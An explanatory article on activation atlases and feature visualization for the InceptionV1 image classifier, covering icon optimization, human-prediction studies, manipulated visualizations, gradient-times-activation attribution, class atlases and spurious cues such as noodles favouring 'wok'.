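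At every step the program pads the image, shifts it several times by up to eight pixels, rescales it to between about 67% and 103% of its size, and rotates it by up to 20 degrees, choosing the shifts, scale and rotation at random. It then measures the activation vector at the middle of the layer's grid and improves the image using Adam, a standard optimization method that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. After 512 steps the result is an icon of 80 by 80 pixels.

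The rendering function can make several attempts at each icon and keep the one with the highest score, but the notebook makes only one. There is reason to make more, since the first picture of the dog-fur neuron in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's example wrongly suggested eyes. The function also returns an empty list instead of the final scores, so the finished atlas does not show which icons matched their targets well.

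An optimization can fail without producing an obviously broken picture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) made pictures for features of a diffusion model, a program that generates images by removing noise in many steps. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. One feature was most active around three stages of denoising. At two of them, the optimized pictures clearly showed a human figure whichever random start was used, as did the dataset images that activated the feature. At the third, the optimized pictures were plain, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 and 3.4 at the other two. A viewer who saw only the plain pictures might conclude that the feature responds to blank areas. For an atlas, the corresponding check would be to run each finished icon through InceptionV1 and compare its activation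 vector with the cell's average.

### What people can predict from synthetic pictures

A picture can match its target closely without helping people much to understand how the network handles photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from such pictures. The study used InceptionV1 with the trained weights that accompany the earlier feature visualization research.

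Each trial used one feature map, meaning the activations of one neuron at all positions of a layer. The participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated the feature map very strongly. The other activated it very weakly. On both sides were reference images for the same feature map, which were either optimized pictures or other photographs with extreme activations.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew the field judged 45 feature maps from the nine layers mixed3a through mixed5b. The researchers chose 36 of the maps at random and nine because they were easy to interpret. When participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, they picked correctly in 82% of trials if the images were synthetic and 92% if they were photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were also more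 confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, covered 80 feature maps and varied the number of reference images:

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
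| Second | One strong | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic pictures contained usable information, and experts used it no better than other participants. Participants also did not do significantly better with feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than with random ones, which counters the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is. But the synthetic pictures were less useful than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a simple baseline.

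The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because the participants also had to judge photographs. The researchers reply that explanations are meant to help people do this, since networks are used on natural images. The two photographs in each trial also came from opposite extremes of activation, so the results are close to the best that either kind of picture can achieve. Choosing between two moderately activating photographs would be harder.

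An atlas shows one icon per cell and doesn't show what the cell's activations are evidence against. In the experiment's closest condition, participants saw a single strong picture and were right 64% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues also found that the synthetic pictures almost always activated their feature maps about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the optimization at a natural activation strength, the pictures had little contrast and showed little that was meaningful. The clear shapes in a feature visualization thus depend on activations well beyond their normal range.

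### Pictures unrelated to how the network treats photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this difference between synthetic and natural images to make feature visualizations show whatever they liked. They built a circuit of six neurons around a neuron in InceptionV1's final layer that responds to feathers. Part of the circuit classifies the network's input as either a photograph or a feature visualization. The circuit passes on the feather neuron's activation if the input is a photograph, and the activation of a neuron that responds to doughnuts if it is a visualization. Visualizing the circuit's output therefore produces a doughnut, although in photographs the output responds only to feathers.

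The classifier was 99.49% accurate on held-out images. Its task is easy because the optimization starts from noise and never produces an image that could pass for a photograph. The researchers then gave every neuron in the final layer such a circuit, so that each neuron's visualization showed a class other than its own. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small modification made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa instead.

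Geirhos and colleagues also fooled the method without a separate classifier. They modified a layer of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, by adding computations that stay at zero for natural images and switch on only at the much stronger activations that optimization produces. All 512 neurons in the layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could use tricks like these to hide something from an outside auditor, though the researchers don't know whether anyone will.

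Their experiment on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant to the published atlases. If a synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured the similarity of the activations at each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. It rose only in the last third.

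Geirhos and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Photographs of one class often share backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, and a good picture of the class doesn't need to contain them, so it may score below 1. But missing backgrounds alone don't easily explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects.

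The same paper proves that the problem can't be solved in general by better optimization. Let $f$ be a function that gives a neuron's activation for every possible image. A perfect visualization reveals the images with the highest and lowest activation, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. For any rule that turns this information into predictions, there is another function $f'$ with the same two images and the same two values for which the worst error satisfies

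$$\max_x |f'(x) - \text{prediction}(x)| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint does just as well. The result holds even if the function is known to be a neural network. Someone who knows that a neuron responds most to a dog's face can't deduce whether it responds to a furry spoon at 90% of that strength or not at all.

This theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, which a single badly predicted image can violate, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people often predict correctly from the pictures. A trained network may be much better behaved than the functions in the proof, but the picture alone can't establish that. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualizations to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside dataset samples.

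### From single neurons to averages

The theorem applies to icons with little change. The dot product of an image's activation vector with a fixed target is a function of the image that one more neuron could compute. An icon that maximizes a score based on this function leaves the network's response to other images just as undetermined.

The manipulation should also work on activation atlases, although Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated it only for individual neurons. If every neuron in a layer had a circuit that behaved normally for photographs and differently for synthetic images, the sampled activations, the layout and the averages would stay almost the same, because the atlas computes all of them from photographs. Only the icons would be false, and a reader couldn't detect this from the rest of the map.

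The low similarity in the middle layers is less certain to apply to atlas icons. That test used the output neurons for whole classes, because their correct meaning is known. A target at mixed4c has fewer layers before it in which synthetic and natural images could be processed differently. The test could be repeated for an atlas by comparing an icon's activations in each earlier layer with those of the patches in its cell.

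The percentages from the human experiments were also measured on single feature maps. Borowski and colleagues suggested studying combinations of neurons in future work. Icons might do better than pictures of neurons because they show combinations that the network actually produces, or worse because an average can mix unrelated patches.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari found a case where atlas icons were easier to interpret than pictures of single neurons. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in the layer before the output and the other with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the narrow network, the pictures of single neurons and the icons were about equally easy to interpret. In the wide one, the pictures of single neurons made no sense, but the icons showed recognisable digits and even separated fours with a closed top from other fours. A wide network trained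 on small colour photographs gave a similar result, and its icons distinguished cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

These judgements were made by eye, on networks far simpler than InceptionV1, but they do show that averages can be interpretable even when single neurons aren't. The advantage probably comes from averaging real activations, not just from combining many neurons, since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were interpretable less often than single neurons.

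More recent work has applied the same recipe to other directions. *SALVE* (2025) uses it for sparse autoencoder features, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes concept activation vectors, directions in a layer that stand for concepts chosen by people. Its score, $(h\cdot v)/|h|$, depends on the angle between $h$ and $v$ but not on the length of $h$. Optimizing this score alone often produced fine-grained noise, so rewarding direction over size doesn't prevent such artefacts. With random rotations, rescaling and cropping, the pictures for six concepts, including "boat", "horse" and "pool table", were consistent with the photographs that best matched each direction. This is encouraging for icons, which also depict directions, but agreement on six familiar concepts is a weaker test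 than asking people to predict activations.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) weighted neurons from an entire network so that together they predicted activity in parts of the human visual system. The researchers optimized images for these combinations, showed some of them to people in a brain scanner, and report that the images can be used to influence the brain's responses. Pictures of combinations can therefore carry information that holds outside the network. The experiment doesn't show whether they also describe how the network handles photographs, which a reader of an atlas needs to know.

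*FeatInv* (2025) replaces optimization with a diffusion model trained to generate natural-looking images whose activations match a given set at every position in a layer. These images should be easier than icons to compare with photographs. But an atlas cell supplies only one averaged vector, not one for each position. A generator trained to produce plausible scenes might also turn a meaningless mixture of fur and brickwork into a convincing dog beside a wall.

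The experiments by Borowski and colleagues suggest that an easier addition would be to show a few photograph patches next to each icon. Patches whose activation vectors lie closest to the average would help readers interpret the icon, and with a random sample from the cell, readers could see whether the average describes one pattern or several.

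## Linking places on the map to classes and layers

An icon shows roughly what excites a combination of neurons, but not which of the 1,000 classes that combination supports. The atlas therefore adds attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector raised or lowered the logit of each class. Each cell's label is the class it supports most.

### Activation times gradient

Attribution is simple in a linear model. According to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), we would multiply each feature's value by its coefficient and look for the largest products. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, because the effect of one neuron depends on what the others are doing. The atlas uses the gradient instead, a list of slopes with one entry for each neuron. Each slope gives the rate at which the logit rises when that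 neuron's activation rises and everything else in the layer stays the same. For an activation vector $h$ and a class $c$ with logit $z_c$, the attribution is

$$a_c(h) = h\cdot\nabla_h z_c = \sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_k}$$

Carter and colleagues took this formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, calls the same calculation "Layer Gradient * Activation". The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, with the slope at $h$ staying constant down to zero, so $a_c(h)$ estimates how far the logit would fall if every neuron at that position had zero activation.

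As an invented example, take a layer with two neurons and the activation vector $h$ = (3, 1). Suppose the gradient is (0.2, 0.5) for "fireboat" and (0.6, −0.1) for "streetcar". The attributions are

$$3(0.2)+1(0.5)=1.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3(0.6)+1(-0.1)=1.7$$

A cell of such vectors would get the label "streetcar" even though it also supports "fireboat". The published maps include a case like this at mixed4d, where a group of icons with windows supports both classes.

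Software normally computes gradients backwards, from one output to all the activations that led to it, so getting the attributions for all 1,000 classes would take 1,000 backward passes per photograph. The code that collects the activations works forwards instead. It defines a change to the layer that is zero everywhere except at the sampled position, where it equals $h$, and calculates how all the logits respond. If $h$ grows by 1%, each logit changes by about 1% of its attribution, so this single calculation gives all the attributions. The code stores these 1,000 numbers with the activation vector.

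Max pooling complicates the gradient, because only the largest value in each window gets a nonzero slope. Suppose a window contains activations of 10 and 9, and the rest are zero. The first gets all the credit, 10, and the second gets none, but setting the first to zero would lower the output by only 1, because the 9 would take its place. The gradient is also noisy, because a slight change to the photograph could make the second activation the larger one and move all the credit to it.

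Both Carter and colleagues and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reduce the noise by sharing the gradient among the values in the window according to their size. A forum post, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, contains a version adapted from the original code. For the gradient calculation it replaces the maximum with a smooth ratio, which is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

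$$\tilde m = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i |x_i|}$$

For 10 and 9, this ratio is about 9.5, and the two activations get credits of about 5.5 and 4.0. The credits are only roughly proportional to activation, although the post describes them as proportional. With activations of 10 and 2, the weaker one gets a credit of about −0.8, because a small increase in it lowers the ratio. The released code for collecting activations doesn't seem to include smoothing, so atlases built with it may have noisier labels than the published ones.

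### Where the labels are reliable

At mixed5b the straight line is exact. Only the average over 49 positions and the final weighted sum come after it, so the slope of a logit with respect to neuron $k$ at one position is always $w_{c,k}/49$. The attribution is therefore

$$a_c(h) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\,h_k$$

and the attributions of all 49 positions, together with the constant $b_c$, add up to the logit. A patch counts the same at this layer whatever else the photograph contains.

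Between an earlier layer and the logits there are more pooling steps and many neurons whose output is cut off at zero. Attribution uses a slope, which describes the effect of a small change, to estimate the effect of removing a whole activation vector. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* says that methods using only the gradient show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction. If a strong activation holds a later neuron well below its cut-off, a small change makes no difference, so the slope through that neuron is zero and the activation gets no credit for suppressing the neuron. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) argues that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to inhibition for this kind of reason. It proposes an "attribution atlas", which maps the ways images excite and inhibit a chosen feature.

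*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises a more general worry, that the credit can depend on the order in which we imagine the activations being switched on. In the pooling window, the 10 gets a credit of 10 if it comes first, but only 1 if it comes after the 9. The article treats attribution between adjacent layers as well founded. For layers further apart, it reports that attribution from the output to high-level features has been much more consistent than attribution to the input. This judgement is based on experience, not measurement, and it suggests that attribution is more reliable for the later layers of an atlas than for the earlier ones.

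To label a cell, Carter and colleagues average the attribution vectors of all the activations in it and take the class with the highest average. The same patch of water can have different attributions beside a ship and beside a starfish, and averaging hides these differences. In early layers, the attributions mostly cancel out. Suppose four patches with a striped texture have attributions to "zebra" of 2, −2, 1 and −1. Their average is zero, so a class with an attribution of just 0.05 for every patch could become the label instead. The researchers say that the top classes in early layers are "fairly arbitrary", because textures give the network little information without their surroundings, and that even some areas of mixed4c have chaotic labels.

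A cell's label and its icon also come from different calculations. The icon depicts the average activation after whitening, which plays down whatever is common across the sample, while the label comes from attribution, which uses the unwhitened activations. The average attribution is certain to equal the attribution of the average activation only at mixed5b, because only that layer has the same slopes for every patch. A label that doesn't seem to fit its icon may therefore reflect something the icon leaves out. *Simple Activation Atlas* draws icons but has no code for labels, so anyone studying such mismatches has to add the attributions separately.

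### The map of mixed4c

Animal heads occupy the top left of the mixed4c atlas. Their eyes, noses and fur look like those of mammals in general, not of particular species. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below the heads, followed by legs and feet on different surfaces, then bare ground with labels such as "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". Sand and rock turn into beaches and then into water, seen from both above and below the surface.

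The other side of the map has many variations of text, which could help the network recognise a "menu" or a "book jacket". People are above the text. Round food and fruit are back towards the left, arranged mostly by colour, with labels such as "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Google's announcement, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mentions further areas of leaves, buildings and bridges.

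Some of the labels name things that don't appear in the icons. The water cells have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", but their icons contain no animals. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the cells that show people have labels for things they use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". Carter and colleagues found it reassuring that the same activations identify the sea for "seashore" and for "starfish". But water in an image doesn't show that the image contains a starfish, so these labels are also useful evidence for anyone looking for spurious correlations.

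The labels alone don't show how much the water matters. A class can rank first in a cell with a large average attribution, or with a tiny one that is still higher than those of the other 999 classes. Tiny values can add up when a background fills much of a photograph. If 100 of the 196 positions show water and each has an attribution of 0.05 to "starfish", the water adds about 5 to the logit, as much as a single starfish patch with an attribution of 5. To judge the water's effect from an atlas, a reader would need the attribution values and an idea of how many positions each pattern occupies in a typical photograph.

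### From textures to objects

The maps of successive layers show how the network builds up more specific patterns. Mixed3b contains mostly textures and simple patterns, mixed4c has eyes, leaves and water that many classes share, and the icons of mixed5b correspond more closely to single classes. For "cabbage", the relevant icons in mixed3b are very unspecific. Those in mixed4c clearly resemble leaves, though they could belong to any plant, and those in mixed5b show leaves curled into a ball. Part of the change occurs because positions in later layers cover larger patches of the photograph, which can fit a whole cabbage instead of just a leaf.

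Layers that are closer together also differ. Mixed4a has a vague area of mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and food between them. By mixed4c, the groups form small "peninsulas", which become more specialised in mixed4d and mixed4e. Mixed4b has detectors for text and patterns, which mixed5a seems to use to tell menus from crossword puzzles and rulers. Mixed4b also puts fabrics with similar textures near each other, and later layers show specific types of clothing.

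The icons are better evidence for this progression than the peninsulas. UMAP can create gaps that are not in the activations, so a group that juts out on one map but not on another may not have moved further from its neighbours in activation space.

In the layer mixed4c, sand and water appear in different places on the map, and both have strong attributions to the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single icon shows sand and water together, which Carter and colleagues interpret as a new concept formed from the two older ones.

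The structure of the network makes this interpretation plausible. After mixed5b the network only averages and adds, so sand and water in separate activations would each contribute a fixed amount, whether or not the other was present. For the combination to contribute more than the two do separately, some neuron in mixed5b or earlier has to respond to it. But the merged icon could also arise without such a neuron. A mixed5b position covers more of the photograph than a position in an earlier layer, so it will often take in both sand and water, and its activation vector may simply contain separate patterns for each. Or the cell may average activations from some patches of sand with activations from other patches of water.

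We could test this with photographs of sand without water, water without sand, and both together. If the activations for sand and water together were roughly the sum of the activations for each alone, there would be little reason to call the combination a new concept. If some neurons responded strongly only when both were present, the network would have learned the combination.

### Comparing maps of different layers and networks

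Readers can't directly match a place on one layer's map with a place on another's, because UMAP arranges each layer separately and similar features end up in unrelated positions. The axes of the underlying spaces don't match either, since each layer has its own neurons. The comparisons for "cabbage" and "sandbar" instead use the class as a common reference. Attributions at every layer refer to the same logits, so a reader can find the cells that support "cabbage" on each map and compare their icons. This works less well in early layers, where attributions are small and inconsistent.

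Another option would be to change the released code to sample the same photographs at corresponding positions in two layers, then mark where those activation vectors fall on both maps.

Comparing two networks is harder because neuron 100 in one has no particular relation to neuron 100 in the other, even if both have the same design and training photographs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* asks whether researchers could find the most closely corresponding neurons in different models, and leaves the question open. If a pattern appears on only one of two atlases, the networks may differ, or the sample, the layout or the averaging may have hidden it on the other. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) presents a different kind of map, meant to let people compare representations by eye, which it says common existing approaches don't allow.

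Gilboa and Gur-Ari nevertheless used atlases to compare narrow and wide networks. They checked whether each atlas showed a kind of structure they already knew was in the data, rather than trying to match individual cells, so the position of a group on the map didn't matter. They built each atlas from the whole training set, using a 15 by 15 grid and the settings of the released code.

On handwritten digits, the atlas of the wide network separated twos with a loop from other twos and sevens with a crossbar from other sevens, as it did with the closed fours. The narrow network's atlas showed none of these separations. The researchers then made a version of the data in which they shifted each digit sideways by up to 27 pixels, wrapping whatever left one side of the image around to the other. Networks of the same two widths as before reached similar accuracy on this data, 96.0% for the narrow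 one and 96.8% for the wide one. In the wide network, the activations for each digit formed a ring, and the position along the ring followed the size of the shift. The ring makes sense because a digit shifted by 28 pixels is back where it started. The narrow network showed no clear order of this kind.

Two controls suggest that the structure came at least partly from training. In an atlas made from an untrained network, images of similar colour tended to lie near each other, but the activations formed no clusters and the icons were not interpretable. An atlas made directly from the pixels of the original digits had less distinct clusters and didn't show the finer groups.

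The researchers also tested whether wide networks hold more usable information, without relying on the maps. They trained networks to identify the size of the shift, then froze every layer except the last and retrained that one to identify the digit. The networks had about the same total number of weights, but ranged from one wide hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 narrow hidden layers of 250. All of them identified shifts about equally well, but the wider ones identified digits far better after retraining.

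Some of this gain came from removing a bottleneck. Accuracy rose quickly until the layers had 784 neurons, one for each pixel, where it only matched that of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. It rose more slowly in wider networks, which suggests that they had learned useful features. The narrow networks were also deeper, so this experiment can't fully separate the effects of width and depth.

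A second experiment used small colour photographs from three broad categories: aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. The researchers trained convolutional networks to tell the three categories apart, then retrained only the last layer to name the specific kind of animal or flower. Greater width again made almost no difference to the first task but improved performance on the second. The researchers recorded the best test accuracy reached during retraining, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

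These results support the general finding that a wide network can keep information that its original task doesn't need. They don't directly confirm what the atlases showed, because the networks with rings had learned digits and kept information about shifts, while the retraining experiment started with networks that had learned shifts and tested them on digits. A more direct check would be to freeze the digit networks from the atlases and train a linear classifier to read the shift from the layer before the output. If this worked as well on the narrow network as on the wide ones, the missing ring would be a fault of the map, not a difference between the networks.

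## Maps for one class and for a pair of classes

A label on the full atlas gives only the class that its cell supports most. To understand how InceptionV1 recognises a fireboat, a boat that pumps water onto fires, a reader also needs the cells where "fireboat" ranks second or tenth. Because the stored attributions cover all 1,000 classes, a program can narrow the map to one class, or compare two classes, without running the network again.

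### Fading the icons

The simplest way to narrow the map to one class is to leave every icon in place and change its opacity. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* sets each icon's opacity according to its attribution to the chosen class. For example, icons that contribute a lot to "fireboat" stay visible, and those that contribute little or nothing become transparent. The reader can still see where the relevant icons lie within the whole layer.

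Icons with negative attributions also become transparent, so a cell with no bearing on "fireboat" looks the same as one that counts strongly against it. This loses useful information, because the network chooses the class with the highest logit, and something in the photograph can change that choice by lowering the logits of other classes. Carter and colleagues left negative attributions out of their discussion, but Distill's full-screen atlas lets readers switch between positive and negative influence. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* splits a single image into a part that excites a chosen feature and a part that inhibits it.

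### Fireboats and streetcars at mixed4d

When Carter and colleagues faded the mixed4d atlas for "fireboat", three groups of icons stood out, showing windows, cranes and water. None of these is a boat, so later layers have to combine them. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the researchers faded the same atlas for "streetcar" and compared four areas, the three from "fireboat" and another that contributes strongly to "streetcar". The two classes differ mostly in the background, which is water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars.

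After looking at more photographs of fireboats, the researchers called the pattern "entirely reasonable". They presented it as an example of how a network builds a class from components, not as a fault. They reported tests with pasted images for snorkels and scuba divers, grey whales and great white sharks, and frying pans and woks, but not for this pair.

The evidence that water helps InceptionV1 choose "fireboat" over "streetcar" therefore consists only of attributions, taken from areas that the researchers say they cherry-picked for brevity. Three more blocks of the network follow mixed4d, so these attributions are linear estimates and could be too high or too low. For example, water might matter only when a hull is also visible. An experimenter could check by pasting a strip of harbour water into photographs of streetcars, and a row of buildings into photographs of fireboats, and recording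 how both logits change.

### Keeping only the activations that support a class

Fading leaves most of the map empty, and the remaining icons keep the positions that UMAP computed from a sample of every class. A class activation atlas drops the faded activations and lays out the rest again. Google's announcement includes atlases for "red fox", "ibex" and "artichoke". The red fox atlas shows pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also woods and snow. The ibex atlas shows horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The artichoke atlas shows the vegetable's texture at many sizes, along with purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

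What appears on such a map depends on the rule for keeping an activation vector. One rule keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the one it supports most. Another keeps every vector whose attribution to the class exceeds some threshold, even if it supports another class more. For a class $c$, with $a_c(h)$ as the attribution of the vector $h$ and $\tau$ as the threshold, the two rules are

$$c = \arg\max_j a_j(h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_c(h) > \tau$$

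The following invented values show how they differ for three patches of a snorkelling photograph, with a threshold of 1:

| Patch | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Strongest-class rule | Magnitude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 4.0 | 1.5 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Fish | 2.0 | 3.0 | Drops | Keeps |
| Open water | 0.1 | 0.05 | Keeps | Drops |

The strongest-class rule retains weak background patterns, and Carter and colleagues used it for a "snorkel" atlas that shows ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. But the rule leaves out patches of fish that support some fish class most, even if they also add a lot to "snorkel" because fish and snorkellers often appear together. The researchers switched to the magnitude rule to find such cases. That rule can miss faint backgrounds, which can add up to a lot when they fill much of a photograph.

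For someone looking for faults, losing the fish is usually worse, because a cue borrowed from another class will often support that other class most, and the strongest-class rule removes such vectors. The rule also gives every cell the label "snorkel", since if every vector in a cell supports "snorkel" more than any other class, so does their average. A surprising label, such as "baseball" on a map of great white sharks, can appear only under a different rule. Carter and colleagues note that they could also have filtered by rank, or by rank and magnitude together. Keeping vectors for which the class is among the top five, for instance, would probably retain the fish and much of the water.

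The researchers generally got better results with t-SNE than with UMAP for class atlases, and they suspect the reason is that the data is much sparser. Each vector has one strongest class, so the strongest-class rule leaves an average of 1,000 vectors per class from a sample of a million. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, that is an average of 2.5 vectors per cell, and the code in *Simple Activation Atlas* leaves a cell blank if it has ten or fewer. A map of one class must therefore use larger cells, draw on a larger sample, or average over very few vectors.

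UMAP's stronger attraction, which packs points into tight clumps, is a more likely reason for t-SNE's advantage than sparsity alone. With a million points the clumps still fill many cells, but with 1,000 they may leave most of the grid empty. Sparsity doesn't fully explain the advantage because both algorithms look for a set number of neighbours. If only five vectors show some rare pattern, both will treat unrelated vectors as their neighbours. The notebook's suggested perplexity of 50 should make this worse for t-SNE than UMAP's setting of 20 neighbours does.

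### Placing two classes on one axis

Comparing two class atlases by eye is hard, because t-SNE arranges each of them separately. Carter and colleagues therefore combined the two into one map. Its horizontal axis shows how much more an activation vector supports one class than the other, and t-SNE arranges similar vectors near each other along the vertical axis. With class $A$ on the left and class $B$ on the right, the horizontal position of $h$ is

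$$x(h) = a_B(h) - a_A(h)$$

This axis has a definite meaning, unlike the directions on a UMAP layout. Under softmax, the ratio of class B's probability to class A's is $e^{z_B - z_A}$. At mixed5b, where attributions are exact, a patch therefore multiplies that ratio by $e^{x(h)}$. If "snorkel" is on the left and "scuba diver" on the right, a patch at 0.7 roughly doubles the probability of "scuba diver" relative to that of "snorkel".

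The axis doesn't show how strongly a patch supports either class. Attributions of 5.0 and 4.5 put a patch in the same place as attributions of 0.6 and 0.1, but only the first patch matters much when either class is compared with a third. Filtering by magnitude beforehand removes most of the weak patches, so an icon near the centre of a filtered map probably shows something that both classes share.

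The vertical arrangement is less reliable than that of an ordinary atlas because only one dimension is left for t-SNE. A point on a plane can have five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, but a point on a line can have only two, so t-SNE will place more vectors beside others that they don't resemble. However, the vectors in one cell have similar horizontal positions, so averaging them won't hide differences in which of the two classes they favour.

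### Steam locomotives, baseballs and noodles

On the map of snorkels and scuba divers, the "snorkel" side has clear tubes and some bird-like creatures, which Carter and colleagues don't explain. The "scuba diver" side has shark-like creatures and a round, shiny, metallic object whose icon has a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network seems to recognise a diver's air tank with detectors that it also uses for locomotives.

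The map of grey whales and great white sharks has an icon that resembles a baseball. Google's announcement points out a similar icon on the atlas for "great white shark" alone, among water and triangular fins. At mixed5b, its strongest attributions are to several kinds of ball, with "baseball" first. Carter and colleagues think one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

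The map of frying pans and woks shows some expected differences in shape. OpenAI describes frying pans as more squarish and woks as rounder and deeper. The food around them also differs. On the "wok" side, some icons look like noodles and have a strong attribution to "carbonara". They lie fairly close to the centre, so noodles should favour "wok" over "frying pan" only moderately. The researchers then pasted pictures of these cues into photographs, which changed the network's answer often enough to show that the maps were at least partly right.

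In all three cases, the icon's label is neither of the two classes on the map. "Steam locomotive" is an odd label among divers, so it draws attention to an icon that might otherwise be mistaken for diving equipment. A program could find such vectors from the attributions alone by listing those that lie far to one side and support a third class most. The icon then helps a person guess what to paste into a photograph.

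Averaging alone could produce a label like "baseball" if a cell contained some patches of baseballs and some of sharks' mouths. Their average could support both classes even if no single patch did. The magnitude rule excludes this on a map of one class if the program applies it to each vector before averaging, because every vector on the map for "great white shark" must then support that class by itself. If the cell's average supports "baseball" even more, at least some of its vectors do too, and these vectors support both classes.

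This doesn't establish what the patches show. The simplest check would be to see whether the photographs used to make the icon contain air tanks, locomotives or both. The released code reads each photograph's label and identifier while it collects the activations but saves neither, so this check requires changing the code first.

The three maps also give little evidence of how common such faults are. InceptionV1's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and Carter and colleagues warn that not all comparisons reveal cues that work.

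### Surroundings, accidents and resemblances

The cues on these maps have different origins. Some come from the object's usual surroundings, such as water for fireboats, rocky hillsides for ibexes, and buildings for streetcars. These links would hold in almost any collection of photographs, though not in every photograph, since a fireboat may be in dry dock.

Other cues accompany an object because of how people took or collected the photographs. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), which alters photographs to see what makes a classifier change its prediction, found several in ImageNet. Many photographs of great white sharks contain cages, because the divers who take them need protection. Anglers hold up their catch for the camera, so a classifier can associate human hands with "tench", a freshwater fish. Only 90 of the 1,300 training photographs for "granny smith",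 a kind of apple, carry a watermark, 53 of them from the same picture agency, but the classifier still learned to associate text with the apple.

Noodles are close to the border between these two groups. People cook noodles in woks, so part of the link would probably appear in a new collection of photographs. But people also cook them in frying pans, and how much more often noodles appear with woks depends on whose kitchens and restaurants the photographs show. OpenAI calls the noodles "correlated, but not causal", and considers the case particularly interesting because its structure resembles that of errors involving fairness and bias. The noodles count as an accident of the data if the network relies on a difference in frequency that other collections don't share.

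The baseball and locomotive examples result from visual resemblance, not from objects appearing together in training photographs. A network could confuse stitching with teeth even if no training photograph contained both a baseball and a shark. Carter and colleagues use the term "multi-use features" for detectors that respond to very different things that look alike. One proposed explanation for these detectors is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

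The distinction affects how someone might repair the network. Removing noodles from the training photographs of woks should weaken the link between the two. The same approach wouldn't work for baseballs and sharks, since presumably hardly any training photographs of sharks contain baseballs. The network can also classify ordinary photographs of baseballs and sharks correctly, because the rest of the scene distinguishes them. The shared detector causes errors mainly on combinations that the training set lacks, such as a baseball in the sea.

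A patch at mixed5b counts the same whatever surrounds it. A patch that excites the shared detector therefore adds as much evidence for "great white shark" on a baseball field as in the ocean, and only evidence from other patches can outweigh it.

### When water counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. This is a poor test of whether a classifier has a fault. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so one could be used to predict the other quite well, though neither causes the other. Similarly, water in an image is a good reason to doubt that a blurred vehicle with many windows is a streetcar, even though water doesn't turn a boat into a fireboat.

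*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, adds the condition that a spurious attribute must be associated with a class but not predictive of it. This would exclude water, which helps to predict "fireboat" when the alternative is "streetcar". Read literally, it would also exclude noodles, which help to predict "wok", at least within ImageNet, if the researchers are right about the photographs.

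Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, offer a more practical set of terms. Let $C_k$ be all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ all images that contain some feature, such as water. The feature is correlated with the class if it often occurs with the object but also occurs without it, so that

$$C_k \cap S \neq \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \setminus C_k \neq \varnothing$$

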